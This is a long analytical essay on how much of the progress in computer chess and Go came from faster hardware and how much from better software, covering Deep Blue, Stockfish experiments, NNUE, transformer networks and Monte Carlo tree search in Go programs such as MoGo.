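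Because both sides searched the same number of positions per second, the chip's advantage had to come from what it did with each one. According to Fotland, Hsu credited the team's work on avoiding typical computer weaknesses. The margin might have been smaller against human players, as might the chips' overall score of 95% against PC programs. The computers were also far from equal in computing power. Even at 10,000 instructions per position, the slowed chip did more work than a 180 MHz processor could have done. Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from human experts, but the machine could apply so much of it so quickly only because Hsu had built it into silicon.

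The two matches against Kasparov are a poor test of what the new knowledge was worth. Between the matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips, made each chip about 25% faster, increased the number of patterns from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and added a circuit that detected repeated positions. Deep Blue's score rose from 2 points out of 6 to 3.5, which the Elo formula converts to a gain of about 180 points. Doubling the speed explains 60 to 77 of these points under the two planning rules, and better knowledge could explain the rest. But the whole gain could also be luck, because two equally strong machines would produce a difference this large more than one time in five.

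Deep Blue Jr. offers a better comparison because it had 24 chips in both years. In its preparation matches for 1996, it drew with Patrick Wolff, beat Ilya Gurevich 1.5–0.5 and lost 2–0 to Benjamin, scoring 2.5 points out of 6. In 1997 it beat Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde 1.5–0.5 each, and also did well against the team's own grandmasters. The faster chips should have added only about 25 rating points. Most of the improvement probably came from the evaluation function and from fixing the 1996 bugs, though the matches were short and the opponents changed.

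Stored endgame results and specially prepared openings matter less as explanations for the 1997 victory. The team had stored the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces, but only one game came near an endgame where this could have helped, and the chips already had enough built-in knowledge to handle that endgame. None of the openings the team had prepared specially for Kasparov came up.

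Campbell and colleagues attribute Deep Blue's victory to a combination of large search capacity, selective extensions and a complex evaluation function. They also list ways better software could have used the same machine more effectively. Deep Blue did not use null-move pruning, a method that skips a line if a player would still be doing well after passing a turn. The team had found the early research on pruning unconvincing, but by 2001 they thought pruning might have improved the search significantly.

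In 1997 the Deep Blue team stopped practising against PC programs because they were too easy to beat. By 2005 Campbell suspected that the best commercial programs were as good as Deep Blue, which he attributed to better search and evaluation as well as faster processors. Hippke estimates that a later version of Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a desktop computer from 1994, which suggests that better software could eventually have replaced most of Deep Blue's speed.

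## How much of the gain in chess came from better software

By 2005, programs on ordinary PCs seemed to play about as well as Deep Blue, thanks to both faster processors and better software. Estimates of hardware's share of the progress in chess range from about 30% to about 90%. They differ partly because they cover different periods, but more because they use different methods.

### Sixty years of programs on one line

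Thompson and colleagues compiled the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from computer championships after that, so the series combines two rating pools. A straight line fitted to 31 data points rises by 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase in positions per second, or 73 points per doubling. It accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings.

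Judging by the yearly trends, software seems to account for little of the gain. Speed grew by an average of 38% a year, a factor of 10^0.14, so the line predicts a gain of 0.14 × 242, or 34 points a year. The actual gain was 37.6 points a year. By this estimate, faster computers accounted for 90% of the progress, and everything else for less than 4 points a year.

But the regression would give much the same answer even if software had produced more than half of the gain. Suppose that a tenfold increase in speed adds 120 points, and that better software adds 21 points a year on any machine. Ratings then rise by 0.14 × 120 + 21, or about 38 points a year. Because the regression has no measure of software quality, it attributes the whole rise to speed and gives 38 / 0.14, or about 270 points per tenfold increase, more than twice the true value. If both trends were perfectly smooth, speed would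 also account for 100% of the variation. The 88% measures how close the programs lie to the line, not the share of progress that hardware caused.

A standard remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, testing whether unusually large jumps in speed go with unusually large jumps in rating. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues report that this lowers the effect in chess from 242 points per tenfold increase in speed to 93, with a standard error of 55. At that rate, the growth in speed would explain 13 points a year, about a third of the progress. They point out that the test is strict because it requires a faster machine to improve ratings at once, while programmers may need time to exploit it. The result is also extremely noisy, since changes in speed explain only 3% of the variation in rating changes and the typical error is 1,767 points, ten times that of the main regression. The estimate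 of 93 is therefore no more trustworthy than 242, but the drop shows how much of the larger figure comes from speed and ratings rising over the same period.

Positions per second also depends on software. When Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020, the program examined about half as many positions per second but became about 100 Elo points stronger, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Because the regression measures computing power in positions per second, this software improvement would appear in it as a loss of about half the program's computing power.

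Another approach is to take the value of a doubling from somewhere else and multiply it by the number of doublings. Growth of 38% a year is about 0.46 doublings a year. The answer depends heavily on the value chosen:

| Points per doubling | Origin of the figure | Points a year from speed | Share of the 37.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Regression on changes | 13 | 35% |
| 50 | Upper estimate for Deep Thought 2 to Deep Blue | 23 | 62% |
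| 60 | Rule of thumb on chess forums | 28 | 74% |
| 73 | Main regression | 34 | 90% |
| 95 | Belle's self-play matches | 44 | 117% |

The last row cannot be right for the whole period unless new software made programs weaker. Self-play may exaggerate the value of speed, and that value also fell as programs improved. Still, hardware would account for half of the progress if a doubling of speed were worth only about 40 points, and most direct experiments on programs from before 2000 found more than that.

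### Subtracting hardware from the rating lists

Chess programs gained an average of about 50 points a year over four decades, and Grace estimates that about half of this came from hardware. The rule of thumb in the table gives a similar share, since it attributes 28 points a year to hardware, or 56% of the gain. The data are noisy, however.

That year the Swedish list of chess computers moved to new machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. At about the same time it added a new program, Deep Rybka 3. The list's top rating jumped, having hardly moved in the years before, and it hardly moved in the years after. Grace concluded that the new machines and the new program had each produced a large gain. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the change of hardware. The rest of the jump in the top rating was about as large as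 the jumps on two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, when the new Rybka arrived, and neither of those lists had changed its machines.

Grace also tried to divide the 120 points. Comparisons of Rybka on different machines suggested that doubling the number of cores adds 30 to 60 points and that a 64-bit system adds about 30. Two doublings of cores would then account for 60 to 120 points and the 64-bit system for about 30, which leaves at most about 30 for doubling the processor speed. That is well below the usual rule of 60, but these programs were already far stronger than any human, and returns had been falling.

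Comparisons on equal hardware measure the software gain directly. In 2013 the best program on the CCRL list, Komodo, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, with the same number of processors. That is about 37 points a year from software alone, as much as the average yearly gain from all causes in Thompson and colleagues' data. Grace warned against applying this rate to earlier years, because nearly all of the gain came in one jump.

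### A modern program on a 1994 PC

*Measuring hardware overhang* estimates how strong Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would be on older hardware. Stockfish 8 played 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and several older programs. Hippke slowed the copies by limiting how many positions they could examine, then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into processor speeds, and the speeds into years. Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, executes 70 million.

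A desktop computer of that period could examine only a few thousand positions a second with Stockfish, while Deep Blue averaged 126 million. If the estimate is right, Stockfish needed to examine fewer than one position for every 10,000 that Deep Blue did.

Hippke never ran Stockfish on a real 486. Every copy had the same amount of memory, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. Hippke later estimated that memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, but Christiano was less sure and wanted memory scaled down along with speed. Hippke put the error in the speed conversion at perhaps 20%, and certainly below 50%, and the error in the dates at up to two years.

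The ratings are less reliable, because Stockfish and Kasparov were rated in separate pools of players. At this level, doubling the speed adds roughly 100 points, so a 100-point error would move the date by a year or two. That could remove most of the three-year lead over Deep Blue, but not the difference between a desktop PC and a supercomputer.

The hardware overhang that Hippke found in chess peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. Hippke was interested in AI systems that take far more computing to create than to run. If somebody finds a better method when suitable machines are already plentiful, the new system can run on all of them at once.

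The size of the overhang depends on the method. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that relies on a large neural network. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half as much computing to reach the same level. Some older machines could not run a network of that size. A better method that needs more memory or a new kind of processor leaves most of the old machines unused.

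### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In July 2021, Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested Rebel 6, a later version of a program that had won the world computer championship in 1992. Hippke and Christiano had both favored the 1997 version of Fritz, but it could not communicate with modern testing software. Rebel played 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish and lost them all.

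Published ratings put Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. A gap that size corresponds to a score of about 0.15%, or three draws and 997 losses in 1,000 games. Rebel scored even less in the match, although a modern machine should have narrowed the gap. Either the published gap is too small, or the adaptor that Rebel needed to communicate with modern software made it play worse. The match therefore can't be used to estimate how much the faster hardware improved Rebel's play.

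Hippke got a usable result from two programs closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor costing less than $1,000 ran Stockfish at 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so hardware had become about eight times as fast. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Eight times as much computing closed 189 points of the gap between them.

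The full gap is 379 points on the CCRL list, where programs play many different opponents, and 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other. Hippke divided the 189 points attributed to hardware by each figure and concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress, and software the rest.

But this division uses the wrong total. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they already exclude any gain from faster machines. They measure the software's contribution, and hardware's 189 points come on top:

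hardware's share = 189 / (189 + 379) = 33%

With the larger gap of 631 points, the share falls to 23%.

Even the 189 points may overstate the gain from hardware. Hippke simulated the newer processor by giving Stockfish 3 more time, but much of the real processor's extra speed comes from having 16 cores instead of four, and chess programs do not get the full benefit of additional cores. The figure also measures only the old program's gain from the speed-up. A full account would need either the new program's gain from the faster machine or the gap between the two programs on that machine, and Hippke measured neither.

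The numbers also seem to be on different scales. The first three doublings of computing, an eightfold increase, closed an average of 63 points each, and two more brought the programs level. If the gap really was 379 points, those last two must have closed about 95 points each, although returns normally fall with each doubling. Differences in game length may explain this, since Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less per side and the CCRL games were much longer.

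Better software improved play as much as five doublings of computing power would have (a factor of 32), and better hardware supplied three more doublings (a factor of 8). Measured this way, hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings, or about 38% of the gain.

Hippke's earlier estimate, made in a comment on Christiano's post, that hardware contributed about 30% of the gain over 25 years is less reliable. Hippke compared a software gain of 700 points over eight years with a gain of 375 points from a 400-fold increase in computing, at 70 points per doubling. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which would add about 600 points and raise hardware's share to 46%. If computing grew only eightfold in that time, as Hippke found about a week later, the share drops to 23%.

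| Estimate | Period | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, yearly trends | 1957–2019 | 90% |
| Thompson and colleagues, regression on changes | 1957–2019 | about 35% |
| Grace | four decades to 2013 | about 50% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13, as Hippke calculated it | 2013–2021 | 30–50% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13, with hardware added to the total | 2013–2021 | 23–33% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13, counted in doublings | 2013–2021 | 38% |

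The lower hardware shares for recent years are plausible because each doubling of speed now adds fewer points than it did in the 1980s, and because software has improved unusually fast. They are a poor guide to the decades before Deep Blue, when a doubling added many more points.

### Old and new programs on old and new machines

None of these calculations separates general improvements in software from improvements that only help on a large computer. Christiano designed an experiment to do so in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* It takes an old program and a new one, each close to the best of its time, and compares them twice:

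1. The old program runs on the hardware of its own day, and the tester finds the smallest amount of computing with which the new program can beat it.
2. The new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computing the old program needs to compete.

In Christiano's example, the new program beats the old one with 1% of the old machine's computing power, while the old program needs 10,000 times the modern machine's computing power to match the new one. The new software is therefore 100 times as efficient at the old program's level of play and 10,000 times as efficient at the new program's level. The 100-fold difference between these figures arises because the new program is adapted to larger computers.

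Christiano suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old program and a recent Stockfish as the new one. The new program would be limited to the old machine's memory, and a third program would be a check, since results between two opponents can mislead. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. In the discussion, Hippke reduced the plan to four ratings, one for each pairing of a 1997 or 2021 program with a 1997 or 2021 PC. Christiano wanted full curves of rating against positions searched per move, because a single pair of machines could give an unrepresentative answer.

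Hippke's 2020 tests had covered much of the first comparison, and Christiano said the tests would probably earn a $1,000 prize. The match with Rebel was an attempt at the second comparison. After the 1,000 losses, Hippke estimated that getting even ten draws would take 15 days of computing, or one day on a 16-core machine. Hippke was on vacation without a good computer and offered to help anyone who could run the games.

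The Stockfish project's matches between versions 14 and 17 used nearly the same design, but they covered a much shorter period and varied thinking time instead of hardware. When both versions got more time, version 17's lead grew on the game-pair scale, although draws shrank it in ordinary Elo. This suggests that part of the newer version's advantage appears only in deeper searches, as the joint view predicts.

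### Gains since 2020

The largest recent step came in September 2020 with Stockfish 12, the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network. It was roughly 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11 (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*) and ran on ordinary laptops. The Stockfish project reported that the new version won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost in matches.

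The network is an NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network", a type that programmers first developed for shogi, or Japanese chess. A typical move affects only part of the network's calculation, so the program can reuse the rest from the previous position. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on a normal processor. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman guessed, without measuring it, that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to catch up.

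Ordinary computers in 2020 could use NNUE, but an old computer would not get its full benefit. The Stockfish project noted in *Introducing NNUE evaluation* that the gain depended on the hardware. A commenter on Christiano's post recommended Stockfish 11 for the experiment because the neural version needs more memory than a PC had in 1997.

Progress continued after the switch. Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, released in 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. That figure comes from the project's own tests, which showed a gap between versions 3 and 13 that was 1.7 times as large as the gap on the CCRL list. Reduced by the same factor, the gain is about 48 points a year, close to the 47 a year that CCRL shows between versions 3 and 13. Either figure is more than ten times the yearly gain that remains for everything except computing power in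 Thompson and colleagues' trends.

Stockfish 16.1 dropped the last of its handwritten evaluation. The project's tests then showed gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over version 16, 46 for Stockfish 18 over version 17, and 44 for Stockfish 19 over version 18. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives estimated ratings of 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for version 18, but they come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable.

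According to the Stockfish project, Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 with roughly the same quality. That is equivalent to at least 2.6 doublings of hardware speed in about three years. Desktop processor speed doubled three times in the eight years from 2013 to 2021.

Leela Chess Zero has improved in a different way, through a new network design. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) replaced a convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, and any square can draw directly on information from any other. An added component adjusts the links between squares to the position, so that a rook's square, for example, can attend to the squares a rook's move away.

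The old and new networks were almost the same size, at 195 million and 191 million adjustable parameters. Both versions of Leela played on the same graphics processors with equal time. In 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the new version was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points, each with a margin of error of 7. The longest games allowed four times as much search as the shortest, so the advantage shows little sign of fading with more computing. The new network also needs about 40% fewer arithmetic operations for each evaluation.

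We can't tell from the match how much of the gain came from the design alone, because the two networks were trained separately. Monroe and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a smaller experiment. They trained two networks of about four million parameters on the same games, one with the component for piece geometry and one with a standard encoding of the squares. The first was 83 points stronger when both played without search. A network with the geometry component and only 2.5 million parameters played about as well as the larger standard one, using around 60% of the computation per evaluation. This gain came from fitting the network to the structure of chess. Sutton expects this kind of specialised knowledge to lose out in the long run, but so far the gain has persisted as the search grows.

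### The computing behind the software

Even the gains Stockfish makes on fixed hardware depend partly on hardware, because its developers use a great deal of it to find improvements. According to Monroe and colleagues, the project keeps thousands of processor cores busy testing more than 10,000 proposed changes a year. The Stockfish project announced with version 16 that its testing system, Fishtest, can now use tens of thousands of cores.

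The tests need so much computing because most successful changes are tiny. A release gains less than 50 points in total, so a typical change can be worth only a point or two. If half the games are drawn, it takes about 60,000 games to measure a difference to within 2 points. When the project introduced its neural network, it published the result of a 60,000-game test in which each side had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. At about half a minute per game, such a test takes one core about 500 hours, or three weeks.

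One core of a good 2021 desktop processor runs Stockfish roughly 700 times as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. The same 60,000 games would have taken about 40 years on that Pentium. Programmers in 1995 could have played faster games or fewer of them, but they would then have missed most improvements of one or two points, especially those that only show up in deep searches. They could probably have written any single line of a later Stockfish, but they had no way to tell which of thousands of plausible changes made the program better.

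The neural networks also required computing to produce their training data. The developers trained Stockfish's first network on evaluations of millions of positions, each produced by a search of moderate depth. In effect, the network learned to predict the older program's search results without searching. Later versions also learned from data produced by the Leela project. Leela generates its training games by playing against itself, and Monroe and colleagues say this takes by far the most computing of any part of the process, because each position typically needs hundreds of network evaluations. They avoided most of that computing by training on games from a 2024 Leela run.

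Tables of solved endgames are a simpler form of stored computation, but they explain little of the gain. The full set for up to seven pieces takes up about 140 terabytes. Hippke put the tables' value at about 50 points. That looks too high for current programs, since the Stockfish project found that the six-piece tables added less than 3 points to version 15.

Chess software improved through shared ideas as well as computing. Grace quotes Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini by himself and credited much of its strength to ideas from the open-source programs Ippolit and Stockfish. Houdart said that twenty years earlier, a programmer had to invent every part of a chess program. Grace found no general acceleration in ratings up to 2013 that could be attributed to this sharing. The fast gains since then came mainly from an open project that also had a large supply of donated computing, so the effects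 of sharing and computing are hard to separate.

The hardware a program plays on accounts for about a third or less of recent progress, and probably accounted for half or more in the decades before Deep Blue. Hardware's recent share must be higher if it also includes the machines used for testing and training. Matches between finished programs cannot measure how much higher, because there is no version of Stockfish developed on 1990s computers to play against.

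## Go before neural networks: fast search, Monte Carlo tree search and their limits

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the program Handtalk beat a strong young Go player with a handicap of 11 stones, which it placed on the board before play began. Handicaps in Go rarely exceed nine stones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, reports that a program first won such a match in 1991, with 17 stones, and that by 2000 none had won with nine.

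### Why chess-style search failed

The more familiar obstacle is Go's large number of possible moves. Even at 200 moves per position, a low estimate, perfectly ordered alpha-beta search has an effective branching factor of about 14, compared with 5.9 in chess. By Knuth and Moore's formula, a 12-ply search must then evaluate 128 trillion final positions in Go and 3.7 billion in chess. At 200 million positions a second, a machine would need more than a week for Go and 18 seconds for chess.

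Enough hardware could overcome that, but the program would still have to judge the positions where its search ends. Gelly and Silver (2011) call counts of material and available moves "next to worthless" in Go, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*. The consequences of a move may appear only 50 or 100 moves later, too far ahead for a few extra plies of search to reach.

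Programmers responded by building human knowledge into their programs. The Many Faces of Go and GNU Go, two of the leading programs, matched the board against large databases of hand-made patterns and ran small local searches to decide whether groups could be captured. Faster computers allowed more of these local searches, but the search of the whole board stayed shallow. Gelly and Silver judge that after 30 years of such work, programs had, at best, the positional understanding of a weak amateur.

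### Hsu's forecast of a trillion positions a second

In his 2007 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hsu argued that Go programmers were underestimating brute force, as chess programmers had 40 years earlier. He predicted that Deep Blue's method would produce a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years.

Hsu proposed a solution to each obstacle. Null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used, could cut the branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of moves. For 200 moves that is 3.8, so a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies. To judge the final positions, the program would work out whether each group of stones would live or die, store the answer, and reuse it until a nearby move changed the situation. He thought this might require searching between 1,000 and 1,000,000 extra positions per evaluation.

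Hsu expected a 100-fold gain in speed from a modern chip, another 100-fold gain from combining 480 of them, and a third 100-fold gain from ten years of progress in chip-making. Together, these gains would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, able to search more than 100 trillion positions a second. His "gut feeling" was that a trillion a second would be enough.

The forecast depends heavily on how many positions the machine must search to evaluate each final position. If it must search 1,000, a machine searching a trillion positions a second could evaluate a billion final positions a second, five times as many as Deep Blue. If it must search a million, it could evaluate only a million final positions a second, 200 times fewer than Deep Blue. Hsu had no working program to show which figure was closer.

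AlphaGo's win in 2016 proved Hsu right about the date. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post from that January, says other experts had expected to wait at least another decade. But AlphaGo did not use Deep Blue's method, and the post says brute-force methods have no chance in Go. By the end of 2013, every strong Go program used Monte Carlo tree search. A chess-style machine as fast as the one Hsu proposed seems never to have competed, so his claim that enough speed would make the method work remains untested.

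### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) replaces the evaluation function with playouts, which are simulated games played to the end. The program needs only the rules to know who won. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing each one by a rule that favors good results and little-tried moves.
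2. **Expand.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Play out.** From there it plays random or partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. **Back up.** It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree.

The standard selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. The program picks the move with the highest value of

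Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average result of the playouts that began with the move (1 for a win by the player to move, 0 for a loss), n is the number of those playouts, N is the number of playouts through the current position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the program tries a move more often and slowly grows while the program tries others.

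Suppose that c is 1 and the program has run 100 playouts from a position with three moves:

| Move | Wins / playouts | Average, Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.600 | 0.277 | 0.877 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.892 |
| C | 2 / 10 | 0.200 | 0.679 | 0.879 |

The program tries B next, although A has the best average. If that playout loses, B's total falls to 0.870 and the program turns to C. If C loses too, its total falls to 0.830 and the program returns to A. Over time, the program gives most playouts to the best move but never permanently abandons the others.

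When time runs out, most programs play the move they have tried most often or won with most often. They don't simply choose the move with the highest win rate because, as *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains, a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts is safer than one with 7 wins in 10.

The tree matters because a plain average of playout results is misleading. If the opponent can answer a threat in only one way, random playouts nearly always miss the answer, so the threat looks excellent. Once the tree includes the opponent's replies, the program finds the one that works and sends most further playouts through it, which pulls the average toward the correct value. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually finds the minimax value, but Huang and Müller note in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* that the time required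 grows as a tower of exponentials in the worst case.

### From Gobble to MoGo

In 1993, Bernd Brügmann published the idea of judging Go moves by playing random games. His program, Gobble, had no search tree. Gelly and Silver put it at about 25 kyu, on a scale where beginners start at 30 kyu and rise to 1 kyu before reaching the master, or dan, ranks. Gobble was much weaker than the pattern-based programs of the time, and few researchers pursued the idea until Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter did so in 2003.

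*Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go*, a 2006 paper by Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues, found that the version without a tree gained less from each increase in computing. The tests used the small 9×9 board common in Go research. In each match, one copy of the program ran four times as many playouts as the other, up to 2.56 million against 640,000, with as many as 128 processors sharing the work. At the highest counts, the copy with more playouts won only about 55% of its games in the improved versions of the program, a lead of about 35 Elo points for two doublings. Each match had only 200 games, so this last figure is imprecise, but the decline over the series is clear.

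Running 256 times as many playouts reduces random error by a factor of 16, but no number of playouts corrects the misleading average. Yoshimoto and colleagues concluded that faster hardware could not keep improving the method and suggested combining it with search.

Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone, the first to use MCTS, won the 9×9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. Sylvain Gelly and colleagues then introduced UCT to Go in their program MoGo. On the server where Go programs play each other, the best pattern-based programs of 2006 had 9×9 ratings of about 1800, while MoGo and Crazy Stone reached about 2500 in 2007. Hardware cannot have improved enough in a year to explain a 700-point gain.

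The Many Faces of Go allows a closer comparison, because its author kept much of its Go knowledge when he adopted MCTS. Its 9×9 rating rose from about 1800 in 2006 to about 2700 in 2010. Hardware speed typically doubled every 18 months in that period, so it doubled two or three times in those years. At around 90 points per doubling, faster hardware would explain roughly a quarter of the gain.

Software improvements also made MoGo much stronger at a fixed number of playouts. With plain UCT and 3,000 playouts per move, it won 24% of its 9×9 games against GNU Go. Gelly and David Silver then added RAVE, which credits a move with every playout in which the player makes it at any later point, and so gathers rough statistics on all moves very quickly. With RAVE and initial estimates of move values learned from self-play, MoGo won 69%, a gain of about 340 Elo points.

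Increasing the playouts from 3,000 to 10,000 raised the score further, to 82%, a gain of about 70 Elo points per doubling. At that rate, the software changes added as much strength as between four and five doublings of speed. With RAVE in place, the best value of c was zero, so MoGo dropped the exploration bonus that defines UCT.

### What more computing added

In the experiments that Grace collected on the programs MoGo, FatMan and Pachi, doubling the computing power of an MCTS program adds about 100 Elo points at middle levels of play and less at higher levels. A sixfold increase in speed adds about 260 points, similar to the 200 points that Levy and Newborn give for chess.

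Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Grace's estimate that hardware accounts for about half of this is less reliable than the estimate for chess, because all three programs in the hardware experiments used playouts, but no leading Go program used them for most of those 30 years. If faster processors helped the earlier, pattern-based programs less, hardware's share before 2006 was smaller.

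Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured the value of a doubling in self-play matches with MoGo. In the table, one copy ran twice as many playouts per move as the other, and the Elo formula converts its score:

| Playouts per move | Score, 9×9 | Elo gain, 9×9 | Score, full board | Elo gain, full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
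| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gain from extra playouts on the full board fell from 392 points to 60. In chess, a rise in draws explains much of a similar decline, but it cannot explain this one, because Go programs normally add a fractional number of points to White's score to make up for moving second, so one side always wins.

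The last row is the most relevant to tournament play. In a ten-minute game on the 9×9 board in 2007, MoGo ran about 300,000 playouts per move in the opening and 20,000 in the endgame. Experimenters often used far fewer because large matches take a lot of computing time, so their results overstated how much MCTS gained from hardware in real games. Self-play probably also exaggerates the gain. Bourki and colleagues write that the improvement is much smaller against people or other kinds of program, and cite an MCTS program by Hideki Kato that eventually stopped improving against GNU Go, even with more playouts.

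Adding machines helped MoGo much more on the full board than on the 9×9 board. On the full board, MoGo on 32 machines scored 95% against MoGo on one, a gain of about 515 points, or 103 per doubling. On the 9×9 board it scored 76%, a gain of only 40 points per doubling. Doubling from 16 machines to 32 still gave a 63% score on the full board, but 52% on the small one, which is hardly distinguishable from no gain. Play on the small board was closer to saturation, although the difficulty of dividing one search among many machines may explain some of the shortfall.

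MoGo's developers also ran it on supercomputers. In August 2008 MoGo beat the professional Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone handicap. A version running on 800 processors of Huygens, the Dutch national supercomputer, later beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, with seven stones. These games showed how much programs had improved since 2000, but not how much the 800 processors contributed, because MoGo did not play the same opponents on a single PC. By 2012 Zen and Crazy Stone were beating professionals with four stones. Neither program had improved on that by the end of 2013, when Couëtoux and colleagues put the best programs about four stones behind the top professionals.

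Thompson and colleagues' regression gives a gain of 246 Elo points in Go for every tenfold increase in computing power, or 74 per doubling, which is almost exactly their figure for chess. Computing power explains much less of the variation in Go (49%, against 88% in chess), as we would expect in a game where the best programs gained hundreds of points when a new method appeared.

As in chess, the regression counts some of the software progress as an effect of hardware. In Go, better software also gave programmers a reason to use bigger machines. An 800-processor computer was worth using only once a program could turn the extra playouts into better moves. Such a program has both a high rating and a high computing figure, and the regression attributes the link between them to hardware.

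### Positions that more playouts did not solve

Capturing races were the best-known weakness of MCTS. In a capturing race, two neighboring groups are both trapped, and each can survive only by capturing the other. The players take turns filling the opposing group's liberties, the empty points next to it. If both groups have eight liberties, whoever moves first wins. If one has eight and the other six, the group with eight wins even if the other side moves first, so the winning side would waste a move by playing there.

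A person can usually tell who will win a capturing race by counting liberties, but a tree search program has to work it out by searching through sequences of moves. Eight liberties can be filled in 8!, or 40,320, different orders. Most of these orders are equivalent, but the program still spends playouts comparing them.

Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on two capturing races that a beginner could solve. In one, Black had to play in the race at once. In the other, Black had already won it and needed to play elsewhere. They also tried two ways of adding a separate program that solves such races: giving a bonus to the moves it recommended, and discarding playouts that contradicted it. These are the percentages of good moves over at least 1,000 runs:

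| Version of MoGo | Must play in the race, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 30,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32% | 100% | 58% |
| Bonus for recommended moves | 79% | 95% | 51% |
| Contradictory playouts discarded | 24% | 93% | 0% |
| Both | 84% | 93% | 54% |

In the position where Black had already won the race, 30 times as many playouts made every version worse. The solver helped in the other position, but no version with a solver beat standard MoGo in self-play. The solver could determine who would win a local fight, but not how that fight affected the rest of the board.

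Huang and Müller tested whether other programs failed in the same way. They gave ten leading Go programs two sets of 9×9 positions. They raised the number of playouts per move from 1,000 to 128,000, or seven doublings, in the programs that used them.

The first set had 15 positions in which White was winning with two groups that were safe against sensible play but often died in random playouts. If a playout handles each group correctly 60% of the time and the two fights are independent, both groups survive in only 36% of playouts (0.6 × 0.6), so the program estimates Black's chance of winning at 64% even though Black is losing. The program Fuego had made this kind of error in a 2010 game against a human professional. The game was effectively over by move 12, but Fuego estimated its chances at close to 50% for the next thirty moves.

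Seven of the ten programs could report their estimated chance of winning. Most still rated Black's chances above 50% in more than half of the positions. Fuego did not lower its estimate to 30% in any position, even with 128,000 playouts. When Huang and Müller added a few stones to make one of the two groups completely secure, search could often settle the remaining fight. Two fights together were too deep for the tree to resolve, so the result depended on the quality of the playouts.

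The 33 positions in the second set involved seki, a standoff in which neither side can attack the other without losing its own stones. More playouts helped most programs only slightly, but Aya improved from 27 correct answers to 32. Fuego had no knowledge of seki in its playouts and failed about half of the positions, while Zen and Steenvreter, which had a lot of Go knowledge, solved all 33 at their best. Zen also did best on the first set. Its developers described its playouts as slow but very well informed, so the added knowledge more than made up for the lost speed.

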